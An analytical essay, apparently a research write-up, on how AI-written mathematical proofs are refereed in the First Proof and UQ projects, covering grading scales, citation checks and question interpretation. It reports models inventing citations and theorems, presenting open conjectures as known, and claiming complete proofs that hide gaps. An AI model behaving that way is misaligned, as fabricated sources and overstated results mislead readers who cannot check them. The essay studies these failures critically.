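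The gap in 3C differs because the doubtful step may well be true. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the coin problem, had proved the inequality only for *p* up to 10^−46. ChatGPT claimed a proof for every *p* up to 1/3, which would be a reason for suspicion even before reading the details. The proof depends on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources ChatGPT cited. Even a slightly weaker version of the first lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open. The referees thought this was probably at least as hard to prove as another conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

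So ChatGPT had replaced one open problem with another and presented the second as known. The rest of 3C appears correct, but it is the straightforward part. For a similar lemma in 3B, the referees constructed an explicit counterexample. They didn't need one for 3C, since a proof that depends on an unproved lemma is incomplete even if the lemma turns out to be true.

Answer 8C contains a lot of easy material and is mostly clear and readable, but its most crucial step gets one vague paragraph, which appeals to standard arguments that are not sufficient and cites important works that have nothing to do with the claim. In 6D, the referees found no mathematical errors until the end, where an unjustified claim completes the proof. This unevenness comes up repeatedly in the referee reports, and it helps a specialist decide where to look, because a short paragraph after pages of detail may be where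 the model had no argument.

### Checking the citations

For each citation that matters, the specialist has to check whether the source exists, whether it contains the quoted result, and whether the result's conditions hold in the problem. Checking that the source exists takes no expertise. One UQ answer, from o3-pro, cited a 1994 paper in the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society*, but the reviewer looked up the journal's contents and found no such paper.

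In 4C, ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to Guth's problem and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. The paper exists but contains no such statement. Given the invented theorem, the rest of the proof is trivial, and all three referees noticed. A specialist might have been suspicious even without opening the paper, because Guth had spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on this result and would hardly have done that if one of his own published propositions already implied it.

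A citation that is nearly right is harder to judge. In 8A, ProofCouncil needed a fact about matroids (structures that generalise independence in geometry and algebra) and gave two sources for it. One proves a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the fact is probably true but would take substantial work to prove, which nobody could learn from the sources alone.

A wrong citation doesn't always make an answer wrong. In 2C, ChatGPT credited a smooth construction to a paper whose construction is less smooth than the argument requires. A later paper contains a smooth one, so the referees considered the error easy to correct. The UQ reviewer gave only one reason for rejecting the o3-pro answer, which was that it cited a nonexistent paper. Such a citation is a good reason to distrust the answer, but it doesn't show that the mathematics is wrong.

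In June, the referees flagged incorrect citations in at least six of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers. By October, the leading models cited the literature substantially better, but First Proof's referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

### What a non-specialist could catch

Someone with a mathematics degree but no knowledge of the field could find some of these errors. The last column of the table is a rough, untested judgement.

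| Answer | Flaw | Could a careful non-specialist catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4C | The cited paper does not contain the quoted theorem | Yes, by opening the paper |
| 4D | The inequalities fail when both boxes grow | Yes, by counting exponents |
| 10D | The central definition is invented, and the cited paper is older than the concept in this setting | Probably, by looking up the definition |
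| 2D | A theorem about surfaces that bend without stretching is applied to maps that stretch | Possibly, by comparing the conditions |
| 5C | "Almost everywhere" becomes "everywhere" | Only by comparing the wording closely and knowing that it matters |
| 3C | A lemma is at least as strong as an open conjecture | Could see that the sources lack the lemma, but probably not that it is open |
| 3B | A lemma is false | Unlikely without knowing where to look for a counterexample |

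A non-specialist would also raise false alarms. The UCLA system's answer 7B uses the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, and 7C never properly states which framework its calculation uses. Both answers are correct, because a specialist can supply what is missing. In 2B, a referee flagged a step as unclear, but it follows immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. A non-specialist can save the expert some work by checking references and simple cases, but should be slow to reject an answer just because a step is hard to follow.

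### How long checking takes

The second-batch referees met at Harvard for two days. If all thirty worked both days, they spent 60 working days on 39 answers. Each answer had two or three referees, so there were between 78 and 117 readings, and each would have taken roughly half to three quarters of a day on average, including the report and any discussion. Checking a single answer from scratch probably takes longer, because the referees could read several answers to the same problem and had to understand the problem only once. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took about 39 minutes per answer, averaged over the nine answers with a recorded time.

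Checking times vary widely around the average. A referee can reject an answer like 4C soon after opening the cited paper. But some correct answers were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them, according to an article by Harvard staff writer Eric Moskowitz. One referee accepted 6B as technically almost flawless but found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments are interleaved and unmotivated. Repairing an answer can take much longer than judging it. A referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite 10A, which takes the right approach but carries it out confusingly and incompletely.

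Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, contrasts the two-day meeting with the six months or more that journal review of a typical proof takes. The six months are presumably calendar time, much of it spent waiting, so the difference in hours of reading is probably much smaller. First Proof paid its referees, but Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, still described grading an AI solution as "kind of a painful, thankless task".

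Journal referees often check less than this. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians come to accept proofs, cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson's view that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. It also cites interviews in which editors of leading journals said they first collect quick opinions on a paper's importance. Checking for correctness comes later, is slow, and never guarantees that the paper is right.

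Careful referees can find very subtle errors when the result is important enough. In 1993, questions from the referee Nick Katz exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles and Richard Taylor needed about a year to repair it. But after years of work on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, the referees were reportedly "99% certain" that it was correct and could not check all of the computations.

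Most answers will never get that much attention. Fukui, a psychiatrist who works with AI, submitted a long paper on magic squares (number grids whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum) to a number theory journal in 2026. The reviewer declined to look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs for this problem almost always contain a subtle mistake and that few number theorists would agree to search a long paper for it. Fukui later found a gap in the manuscript.

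## Verdict scales and borderline cases

The grading scale limits how much of their findings judges can record. On UQ's platform, reviewers mark an answer correct or incorrect and rate their confidence. First Proof's second batch used four grades, modelled on the decisions of journal editors.

UQ's confidence rating doesn't make its scale finer, because it measures how sure a reviewer is of the verdict, not how serious the answer's errors are. A reviewer may be certain that a proof has one small gap that anyone in the field could close, but they still have to choose between correct and incorrect. If they choose incorrect and report high confidence, the answer gets the same ratings as one they are sure is hopeless.

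### What "incorrect" can mean

Two UQ rejections show that "rejected" can mean different things. In one, the reviewer rejected an answer about toposes (mathematical structures that behave in many ways like the collection of all sets) because one of its references does not exist. The reviewer did not rule on the mathematics, so the proof may still be sound.

The other answer was about DPLL, a standard procedure that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The reviewer rejected it because it described the question as open. This is reasonable, since the model hadn't solved anything, but for a UQ question that description may well be true. On a two-way scale, such an answer is graded no better than a made-up proof.

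UQ's totals, ten confirmed out of 91 checked, don't show how many of the other 81 had false mathematics, how many had a bad reference, and how many just didn't answer the question.

### How the second batch worked

The first batch of First Proof had no formal grading. For the second, Abouzaid and colleagues collected problems from mathematicians who had a proof of at most eight pages and had kept it off the internet. For each problem, one specialist suggested by its author refereed the human proof.

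The organisers also tried their problems on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. They dropped two candidate problems because a model immediately reduced one to a published result and a model's search found a paper that quickly gives the answer to the other. None of the models solved any of the final ten problems, so these are probably harder for AI than a random sample of research problems with short proofs.

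The organisers ran four systems themselves between May 28 and June 1. Each had 24 hours for the whole set and one attempt per problem, with no human help. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received one prompt per problem. The other three are *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times and combine the results. ProofCouncil and the UCLA system relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Server errors at OpenAI left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6, so there were 39 answers instead of 40.

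The problem authors suggested referees, and the organisers recruited three for each problem. Two or all three of them read each answer, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. The answers carried animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that referees wouldn't know which system had written them. Referees could ask each other to clarify a mathematical point but had to make their own judgements.

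The editorial board then read the reports and issued a single verdict on each answer. In this last step, the editors knew which system had written each answer, which could have biased their verdicts when referees disagreed. However, First Proof published the referee reports, so anyone can compare them with the verdicts.

### Four grades and a test of trust

| Grade | First Proof's definition, in brief | Pass? | Answers |
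| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essentially flawless | All disagreements are stylistic | Yes | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | Yes | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy, which takes significant work to address | No | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | No | 19 |

The line between minor and major revisions matters most, because it separates a pass from a fail. When some referees asked where the lines between grades were, the editors told them to take an answer with a mathematical error or gap and imagine a mathematician who knows the area fixing it. If the referee would be confident enough in the fix not to need to review it, the answer needs minor revisions. Otherwise it needs major revisions.

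This tests how uncertain the repair is, not how long it would take. A revision is major if nobody is sure how to write the missing part, even if it is only one line, whereas adding several pages of routine calculation can be minor. In o3's answer about rules for bounded continuous functions, the slip in Step 1 would be minor, but the false Step 4 would not.

The test also makes a pass depend on how confident the referee is that a fix will work. The editors didn't set a threshold, so two referees who both put the chance at 90% could reasonably give different grades.

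The categories weren't clear even to people close to the project. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, a behind-the-scenes account of how the batch was put together, Gilbert lists one grade as "accept/reject major revisions" and adds, "I actually forget what goes in here".

### The results

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. On problems 8 and 10 the best grade was major revisions, and on problem 4 the editors rejected all four answers. No single system passed seven problems:

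| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Reject | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 |
| UCLA system | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 |

The UCLA system passed as many problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone but cost $4,799 to run, compared with $117. The Momus team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted parts of its run, so its result may understate what the system can do.

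ProofCouncil's total for the second batch is uncertain. Howlett reported that the best model got "six or seven" of the ten problems basically right. The seventh is presumably problem 6, which ProofCouncil never answered. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have received the top grade there, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did and ProofCouncil had done at least as well on every other problem. In October, First Proof announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems in the third batch, two more than in the second. This implies a total of seven for the second batch, so First Proof seems to have counted the unanswered problem as solved.

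Many of the verdicts were easy. Answers 1D and 8D, for example, tried to prove false statements, and any scale would have worked for them. Verdicts were harder when a gap might be repairable, an answer was incomplete, the writing was difficult to follow, or the definition of a grade was ambiguous.

### Gaps that might be repairable

ProofCouncil's answer 8A relied on an unproved "fact" about matroids, and its referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. They spent a lot of time on the supposed fact and had some ideas for proving it, but no proof.

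The answer fits the definitions of both major revisions and rejection. Filling the gap would take significant work, which suggests major revisions, but it's unclear how to fill it, which suggests that the strategy is "not clearly salvageable". The editors rejected the answer.

ChatGPT's answer 10C had a similar fault. The problem was about von Neumann algebras, which are infinite-dimensional relatives of systems of matrices. The answer cited a paper instead of proving the main technical result it needed, and gave no hint of how to apply that paper. One referee placed the answer "between requiring major revisions and outright rejection". All three referees eventually recommended major revisions, and the editors agreed.

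10C probably got a better grade than 8A because one of its referees was sure that the approach works, even though completing it is "by no means obvious or routine". The referees of 8A believed only that the supposed matroid fact was probably true. If that explains the difference, the grades partly measured what the referees knew about the missing step, rather than what the model had written. A referee who found a proof of the matroid fact the next day could reasonably have raised 8A's grade, even though the answer had not changed.

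Settling the debate over 8A would have required someone to do the missing research, not just read more carefully. The choice of grade did not change the number of problems solved, since neither grade is a pass.

Other gaps were easier to place on the verdict scale. The reviewers did not lower 2C below minor revisions for its wrong citation, because anyone could correct the citation using their comments. 10A needed days of expert rewriting, and both referees who recorded a recommendation asked for major revisions.

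Graders may also see a gap where there is none. In 2B, one step seemed unclear but turned out to follow from a textbook formula. If nobody had noticed the formula, graders could have marked the answer down a grade for a correct step.

These cases also suggest how UQ's topos answer might have been graded on the four-grade scale. If the nonexistent reference was easy to replace, the answer would have been like 2C and could have passed, but if the reference stood in for a result that nobody had proved, the answer would have been more like 8A. The UQ verdict doesn't show which was the case.

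### Answers that stop short

A four-grade scale still doesn't distinguish an honest partial answer from a false claim of a complete one. In 4A, ProofCouncil went beyond the existing literature on Guth's problem about maps between boxes, and said clearly that it had not proved the main result. One referee recognised in its answer some of the ideas from Guth's own solution, though not the most novel one. In 4C, ChatGPT claimed a full proof that relied on the theorem it had invented. The editors rejected both answers.

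The rejection of 4A does follow from the definitions. 4A ended by reducing the problem to a complicated inequality, and the referees saw no reason to think the inequality was true or easier to prove, so the strategy wasn't clearly salvageable. But somebody working on the problem could learn something from 4A, whereas 4C would only lead them to look for a theorem that isn't there.

The same thing happened with problem 5, about an equation with random disturbances. The UCLA system listed conditions that would imply the result and acknowledged that it had proved none of them. In 5C, ChatGPT claimed a complete proof but used a misquoted theorem to get past the central difficulty. Both answers were rejected, although the UCLA answer is much safer to give to someone who can't check it.

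An incomplete answer can also pass if the question allows for one. Answer 3A solved the coin problem for only some values of *p*, but the people who posed it hadn't solved it completely either, and the referees asked only for minor revisions.

Some models' answers were also inconsistent about whether they were complete. Momus's answer to 9D began with a statement that the solution was only partial, but much of the rest read as if it were complete. A judge who wanted to reward honesty would have to decide which account to believe. The editors would have had good reason to reject this answer anyway, because it did not give the combinatorial formula the question asked for.

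### Writing that is hard to follow

Under First Proof's rules, a "comprehensible and mathematically correct" solution could not receive a verdict lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. This rule is hard to apply when a referee can't follow an argument, because they may also be unable to tell whether it's correct.

A correct argument that is badly explained can be hard to tell from a decently explained argument with a gap. In the UCLA system's answer 8B, referees found major gaps, incomprehensible explanations or both in two lemmas, and the editors asked for major revisions. In 10A, one referee called some of the calculations "very confusing and unjustified", which makes it hard to say how much of the problem was the writing.

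The referees read the answer to 7B charitably, taking its undefined term "admissible" to mean the condition in the problem statement. On that reading, the proof was correct. They agreed that it would not meet publication standards, but it passed with minor revisions. A stricter referee might have said that the argument wasn't yet a proof because its main term was undefined.

At a journal, the editor would ask the author what the word meant. First Proof gave each system one attempt with no further interaction, so "revisions" describes what a hypothetical author would have to do. This probably makes unreadable answers harder to grade than in ordinary refereeing, where a request for clarification would often show whether the author had an argument in mind.

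### Where the standard itself is vague

Referees can agree about the mathematics and still choose different grades. One referee of 1A, ProofCouncil's answer to a question in computability theory, thought it was correct, with "essentially only expository concerns", and recommended minor revisions. The other called it essentially flawless. The second referee had noticed a misleading, perhaps false, description of the strategy in the middle of the proof, but didn't consider it serious because the technical argument doesn't depend on it.

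If "essentially flawless" means that all disagreements are stylistic, the referee with only expository concerns could have chosen the top grade. The referee who found a possibly false statement arguably had more reason to choose minor revisions, which was the verdict the editors settled on.

The line between the top two grades was also inconsistent across problems. ChatGPT's 6C received the top grade even though one referee described it as "not well written". So did 7C, although it was difficult to verify because it didn't state its framework. The difference between the two grades is therefore little evidence of whether a proof is correct, and First Proof reasonably counted both as passes.

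Attribution caused a bigger conflict in two answers to Problem 2, both of which received a verdict of minor revisions. The problem, from Richard Schwartz of Brown University, was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had answered in a recent paper. ProofCouncil's answer, 2A, adapted parts of that paper line by line, including its terminology and labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that this would probably have led to immediate rejection if a person had submitted the answer to a journal. The UCLA system's answer, 2B, also reproduced Schwartz's arguments. It cited two other papers on the subject but not his, which one referee, evidently Schwartz himself, found "pretty shocking".

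The UCLA and ChatGPT answers to problem 1 also passed because their mathematics was correct, even though the referees called the missing citations egregious. The referees suspected that both systems had drawn on work by the logician Dan Turetsky without mentioning it.

This rule makes sense if the aim is to test whether a system can produce a correct proof, but less so if readers take a pass to mean that an answer is nearly ready to publish. A missing citation can also mislead readers about how the model found the proof. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but someone who didn't might work on it for years. The passing answers all followed his proof, so they are evidence that the systems can adapt a known argument to a new setting, but only weak evidence that they could have discovered the argument themselves.

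As a result, the minor-revisions grade covered two different kinds of answer. Its definition describes a proof with small errors, but in their summaries of the 12 answers that received it, the editors mostly criticized the writing, notation and missing credit. Someone who saw only the grade couldn't tell whether the mathematics needed correction.

### What changed in the third batch

According to *Third Batch* (2026), reviewers in First Proof's next round scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A correct proof that failed to credit its sources could now get a high score for correctness and a low one for attribution. First Proof tested five systems between October 2 and 5, 2026, on ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most 12 pages. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9 and graded the anonymised answers.

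*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a correctness scale from −1 to 1, with two or three referees scoring each answer. An answer counted as correct if its mean score was at least 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* notes that answers counted as correct may still contain small errors that are easy to fix.

| System | Main models | Correct, out of 10 |
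| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Every answer from Humanize contained major errors, and its run cost about $2,000, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone and $1,888 for ProofCouncil. MerLean, a harness that used Astra, solved fewer problems than Astra did alone, so adding a harness doesn't always help.

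The separate scores show that a correct answer can still have poor citations or exposition. Referees judged nine of ProofCouncil's ten answers correct, but only seven had adequate citations, and about a third had a negative average score for exposition. On the second batch's scale, several of these answers would probably have received "minor revisions", a verdict that doesn't show which complaint led to it.

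A blank answer or an acknowledged partial result now scored zero for correctness, while a wrong answer could score below zero. This distinction was missing from the second batch's grading of 4A and 4C. UQ's DPLL answer would presumably also have scored zero, since it was not presented as a solution. The change also had a practical reason, because referees have to spend time checking a wrong proof but not a blank answer. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, Abouzaid described "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings of the second batch.

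Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0, and a system estimates that its answer has probability *q* of being right. The expected score for answering is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, which is above zero only if *q* is more than one half. To maximise its expected total score, the system should therefore leave the problem blank when *q* is below one half.

The number of correct answers gives no such incentive. Siege declined to submit answers to five problems and got three of the other five right. If it had also submitted five wrong proofs, it would still have had three correct answers in the table. Declining helped the referees and raised Siege's average score, but the totals alone don't show this.

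Averaging can also produce the wrong verdict in borderline cases. Suppose, hypothetically, that two referees give a proof 1 and a third finds a serious error and gives it −0.5. The mean is exactly 0.5, so the proof passes despite the error. If the third referee instead gives −1 because of a mistaken objection, the mean is 0.33 and a correct proof fails. The second batch's editors could read the referees' reasons and decide who was right, which seems better for this kind of disagreement. The problem may rarely matter in practice, because referees who discuss an error before scoring would often converge.

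First Proof reported that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in the third batch than in the second. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the grading changed. These changes also make it hard to tell how much of the increase came from better systems. The third batch allowed longer human proofs, which may have made the problems harder. ProofCouncil's second-batch total of seven included the problem it never answered.

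## When the person who asked the question gives the verdict

First Proof relied mostly on referees who had not posed the problems. For UQ, Nie and colleagues also wrote to the people who had asked the questions on Stack Exchange, inviting them to check the AI answers in return for public credit.

Question authors know what they meant, may remember what they already tried, and cared enough about the answer to write the question down. One of UQ's confirmed answers shows how judging without them can leave a verdict uncertain. A poster on the Mathematics site knew from an advanced geometric theory what a difficult integral equals, and asked whether anyone could evaluate it "directly", with more standard techniques. o3-pro did so using the divergence theorem, which students learn in multivariable calculus. The reviewer, a PhD candidate and co-author of the UQ paper, agreed with the result but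 wasn't sure whether the poster wanted an even more standard method. UQ recorded the verdict as "Correct (Borderline)". Rechecking the calculation couldn't have resolved the reviewer's doubt, because it was about what the poster wanted, which the poster could easily have clarified.

However, people who know what their question means may still be unable to check an answer to it, and many post a question because they lack the knowledge to answer it. They may accept a flawed answer because it is useful or agrees with what they already believe. They may also reject a correct answer because it looks nothing like the one they expected.

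Posters can also lose interest, since every UQ question was at least two years old when the researchers collected it. In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page listed ten solved questions, the same number as in September 2025. It also listed 88 GPT-5 answers that had passed the AI screen, none confirmed.

### Three answers that posters approved

The UQ paper reports that the original posters responded positively to three AI answers, in physics, mathematics and statistics. All three answers contain mistakes that a reader can find with fairly little mathematics.

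The physics question was about Miller's planet, from the film *Interstellar*. The planet orbits so close to a black hole that time there runs 60,000 times slower than far away. According to a calculation in an article, radiation left over from the Big Bang would heat the planet to about 890°C. The poster could get only 42 kelvin (−231°C) from gravity alone. They suspected that the planet's motion accounted for the rest, but didn't know how to calculate its speed.

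o4-mini gave a recipe for the full calculation and a simpler approximate formula, but never worked out the effect of the motion. Getting from 42 K to 890°C, or 1,163 K, takes a further factor of about 28, and o4-mini just asserted that the motion supplies "a few tens". The poster replied that an ideal answer would calculate this factor. They would accept the answer anyway, because it had enough detail that they could work it out themselves.

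That verdict is sensible for someone who wanted help, but it's weak evidence that the physics is right. In o4-mini's simpler formula, temperature rises in proportion to the gravitational slowing of time. With a factor of 60,000, gravity alone would give 2.7 × 60,000 = 162,000 K. A few lines later, o4-mini takes the fourth root of 60,000 instead and gets 42 K. It doesn't explain why the two results differ by a factor of nearly 4,000. The 42 K figure came from the poster's own question, so o4-mini repeated an assumption that the poster was unlikely to challenge.

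The mathematics question is whether a certain process produces new numbers in every round. The process starts with the rational numbers and adds every real number that solves an equation whose coefficients and exponents are all rational. It then repeats, with the new numbers also allowed as coefficients and exponents. o3-pro's answer was that nobody knows, but that every round does produce new numbers if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true.

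The poster called this "on the mark" but added that Schanuel's conjecture resolves only some of what they had hoped for. They noted that much of the answer repeated points already made in comments on the question, and wouldn't promise to mark it as accepted on the site. UQ recorded another "Correct (Borderline)" and counted the question as solved, although the answer leaves the main question open. But a UQ reviewer marked o3's answer about DPLL incorrect, although it too said that nobody knows.

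o3-pro did offer more than o3 had, because it gave a conditional result. But its explanation of that result is false. It says that if Schanuel's conjecture holds, then for any irrational α, the number 2^(1/α) cannot solve an equation of the allowed kind whose exponents come from arithmetic on α. Yet 2^(1/α) always solves *x*^α = 2, and the exponent there is α itself. o3-pro had used this very equation earlier in its answer, with α = √2. The conclusion may still be right. The poster seems to have judged mainly the conclusion, which matched comments they had already read.

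The statistics question has the most serious error. The question starts with a table of independent standard normal random numbers with *N* rows and *k* columns, where each row is multiplied by its own fixed scale. The QR decomposition then turns the columns into perpendicular columns of length one, working from left to right. The first column keeps its direction, and each later one loses its overlap with the columns before it. The poster asked for the probability distribution of the resulting matrix, Q, and also asked about the case of a single column.

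DeepSeek-R1 gave a formula for any number of columns. According to Nie and colleagues, the poster replied that the solution appeared correct on a first look and planned to check the details later. A PhD candidate who co-wrote the paper also judged the result correct, but warned that some arguments might contain minor errors or "proceed too swiftly". UQ's *DeepSeek R1* page lists the answer as "Verified" without mentioning these caveats.

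DeepSeek's formula is right for one column and wrong for two or more. It gives the same value when two columns of Q are swapped, but the QR decomposition doesn't treat the columns alike. Suppose there are 100 rows and two columns, and the scale is 1,000 for the first row and 1 for the others. The first column of Q then usually points almost entirely along the first row's axis. The second column must be perpendicular to the first, so its first entry is usually small. A short calculation shows that the first column has the larger first entry (ignoring signs) at least 99% of the time, whereas the formula implies 50%.

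The formula belongs to the polar decomposition, a different way of making columns perpendicular that treats them all alike. DeepSeek's error was writing that an integral "simplifies" to the formula without computing the integral. First Proof's referees repeatedly found hurried steps like this, and a few minutes of simulation would have exposed the error. So at least one of UQ's ten confirmed answers is wrong about the general case that the poster asked about.

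Three published examples are too few to estimate how often posters approve wrong answers. The PhD candidate also missed the statistics error, so the problem isn't limited to posters.

### The right book with invented details

In another UQ case, the AI's answer satisfied the poster but did not satisfy UQ. The poster, on the science fiction site, half remembered a 1970s story in which a man wakes from suspended animation to find that society has collapsed. o3-pro identified it as Wilson Tucker's 1970 novel *The Year of the Quiet Sun*, and the poster commented that this was probably the book. The UQ team posted the AI's answer on Stack Exchange, but it did not stay up. A person then posted an answer that named the same book and cited the AI's answer, and the poster accepted that person's answer.

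UQ marked o3-pro's answer incorrect because it contained made-up publication details. The answer gave the book's length as 150 to 180 pages and described the book as often appearing in anthologies. A Stack Exchange user pointed out that the editions have 192, 221 or 252 pages and that the only collected volume containing the book dates from 1997. The user then asked how far anyone could trust the rest of the answer.

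Both verdicts are defensible. The poster wanted a title and could check the plot against their own memory, so the page count hardly mattered to them. It matters more to someone deciding whether to believe the model's other answers. But UQ did not apply the stricter standard consistently. In the physics case, it accepted the answer because the poster was satisfied, even though the answer had skipped the central calculation. UQ's total therefore mixes answers that satisfied the person asking with answers that a reviewer judged correct.

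### Literal and intended readings

The literal reading of a question is what its words mean, and the intended reading is what the person who asked it wanted to know. The two can differ even in precisely worded mathematics, and a model can then give a valid proof that answers only the literal question.

Erdős Problem 728 is a simple example. It uses factorials, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The question is how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. Without further restrictions, *a* can equal *n*. Both products are then *n*! × *b*!, so the division works for every *b*, and *a* + *b* − *n* equals *b*, which can be as large as you like. A number theorist learns nothing from this answer, so the problem needs some condition to exclude it, such as keeping *a* and *b* below *n* by a fixed proportion.

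*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how participants in the problem website's forum settled what the problem meant. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof from Aristotle, a system that writes proofs in Lean, based on an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The website's statement of the problem was vague at the time, and it wasn't clear that Barreto's version was the one Erdős had intended. Forum participants then agreed on an intended version and classed the proof as a partial result. Within two days of the announcement, the same AI systems had proved the agreed version too.

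The quick second proof made any dispute over the first one irrelevant. But the forum had chosen its reading of the problem after seeing an answer, which is risky even when everyone acts in good faith. People who doubt AI can solve a problem could choose a reading that the answer doesn't satisfy, and enthusiasts one that it does. Sothanaphan's account gives no sign that either happened here.

How a grader interprets the question can affect a score more than the model's mistakes in logic do. In the Gemini study of Erdős problems, Feng and colleagues counted 63 of the 200 graded answers as technically correct, but only 13 as "meaningfully correct", meaning that they addressed the intended question. Grading against the literal wording would have made the success rate nearly five times as high. The team marked another 12 answers as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

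Most of the other 50 failed because nobody had told Aletheia, the Gemini-based agent, which conventions applied, so the evaluators are partly responsible for these failures. "Convolution", for instance, can mean two different ways of combining sequences. In other cases, the website's version of a problem had a copying error or left something out.

Sometimes Erdős himself misstated the problem. Problem 75 asks for a graph (a network of points joined by lines) that needs uncountably many colours if joined points must have different colours, although every large finite piece of it contains many points with no lines between them. Aletheia found a published theorem that provides such a graph. But Erdős had wanted a graph with only as many points as colours. His 1995 paper, which the website followed, omits this condition, though two of his other papers include it. A judge who compared the website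 with the 1995 paper would have found that they matched. Feng and colleagues learned of the omission only by consulting outside experts.

Erdős died in 1996, so graders have to reconstruct what he meant from his other papers and from what specialists find interesting. The accompanying literature search can continue after publication, and in February 2026 Feng and colleagues lowered their count of apparently new solutions from five to four.

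### When the author has only part of the answer

Judges also have to decide how complete an answer must be. Read literally, First Proof's coin problem asks, for each *p* between 0 and 1, whether the heads weigh at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who wrote the problem, had settled only a tiny part of that range, though they thought the inequality might hold for *p* up to 1/3.

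Two of the AI answers were also partial. In the table, *k* is any whole number unless it says otherwise.

| Solution | What it proves | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem authors | The inequality holds for every *p* up to 10^−46 | Not applicable |
| 3A (ProofCouncil) | It holds for *p* = 1/*k*, and for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6. It fails everywhere between 1/3 and 1 except at 1/2 | Minor revisions |
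| 3D (Momus) | It holds for *p* = 1/*k* | Reject |

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the referees considered 3A correct and novel, and that the result for 2/*k* appears to be new. 3D proved less, and its proof repeats a published argument without crediting it. 3D also conjectured that 0 and the values 1/*k* are the only ones that work. That conjecture is false because 3A's result covers 2/7, which isn't of the form 1/*k*.

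So the referees had good reasons to separate the two answers. But 3A still leaves most values below 1/3 undecided, including 0.3. A referee who took the wording literally and didn't know how far the authors had got could reasonably have called 3A incomplete. If Milojević and Sudakov had solved the whole problem, 3A might have failed. What the authors knew probably made the standard more lenient, because it showed how much was realistic to expect.

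3A also missed the authors' main idea, which was to connect the coin problem with a conjecture that is almost 40 years old. That connection would have led to a published result covering all *p* up to 10^−46. The referees listed this as a weakness, but all three recommended minor revisions.

### Whether expectations change verdicts

Neither UQ nor First Proof tested directly whether a judge's expectations change the verdict. That would have required giving the same answer to several judges with different expectations. (Experiments on how a named author affects belief in an argument address a related question.) The two projects offer only anecdotes, which point in different directions.

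In UQ, the mathematics poster approved an answer that agreed with comments they had already read, and neither they nor UQ noted the false statement in it. The poster may have read less carefully because the answer agreed with the comments, or may simply have been short of time. The UQ paper's examples include no case of a poster rejecting an answer because it looked unfamiliar, but this is weak reassurance because only a few of the examples include a poster's opinion.

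In First Proof, judges accepted an unexpected approach several times. All three referees gave the top grade to ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5, which did not follow the authors' proof and established a stronger intermediate result. Problem 9 asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a collection of objects that the numbers count. This leaves a lot of room for taste. Three systems each found a different interpretation, and none matched the authors'. The referees described these as contrived or slightly unnatural, but passed all three.

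These cases are better evidence about referees than about question authors. The referees had instructions to give the most weight to correctness, and most had no proof of their own to defend. Richard Schwartz, who had one for problem 2, wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his. None of the systems produced such a solution, so nobody knows how he would have graded it.

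An author's expectations can be wrong. Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors spent two or three hours trying to prove that the objects in problem 7 always have a certain property. When they looked for a counterexample, they found one immediately. If they had posed the question before finding it, they would have hoped for a proof, and all four AI systems would have sent them a counterexample. A short counterexample would probably have persuaded them anyway. A long proof of an unwelcome conclusion would be a harder test, because a reader who expects an error can stop at the first unclear step.

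### Using what authors know without relying on their verdict

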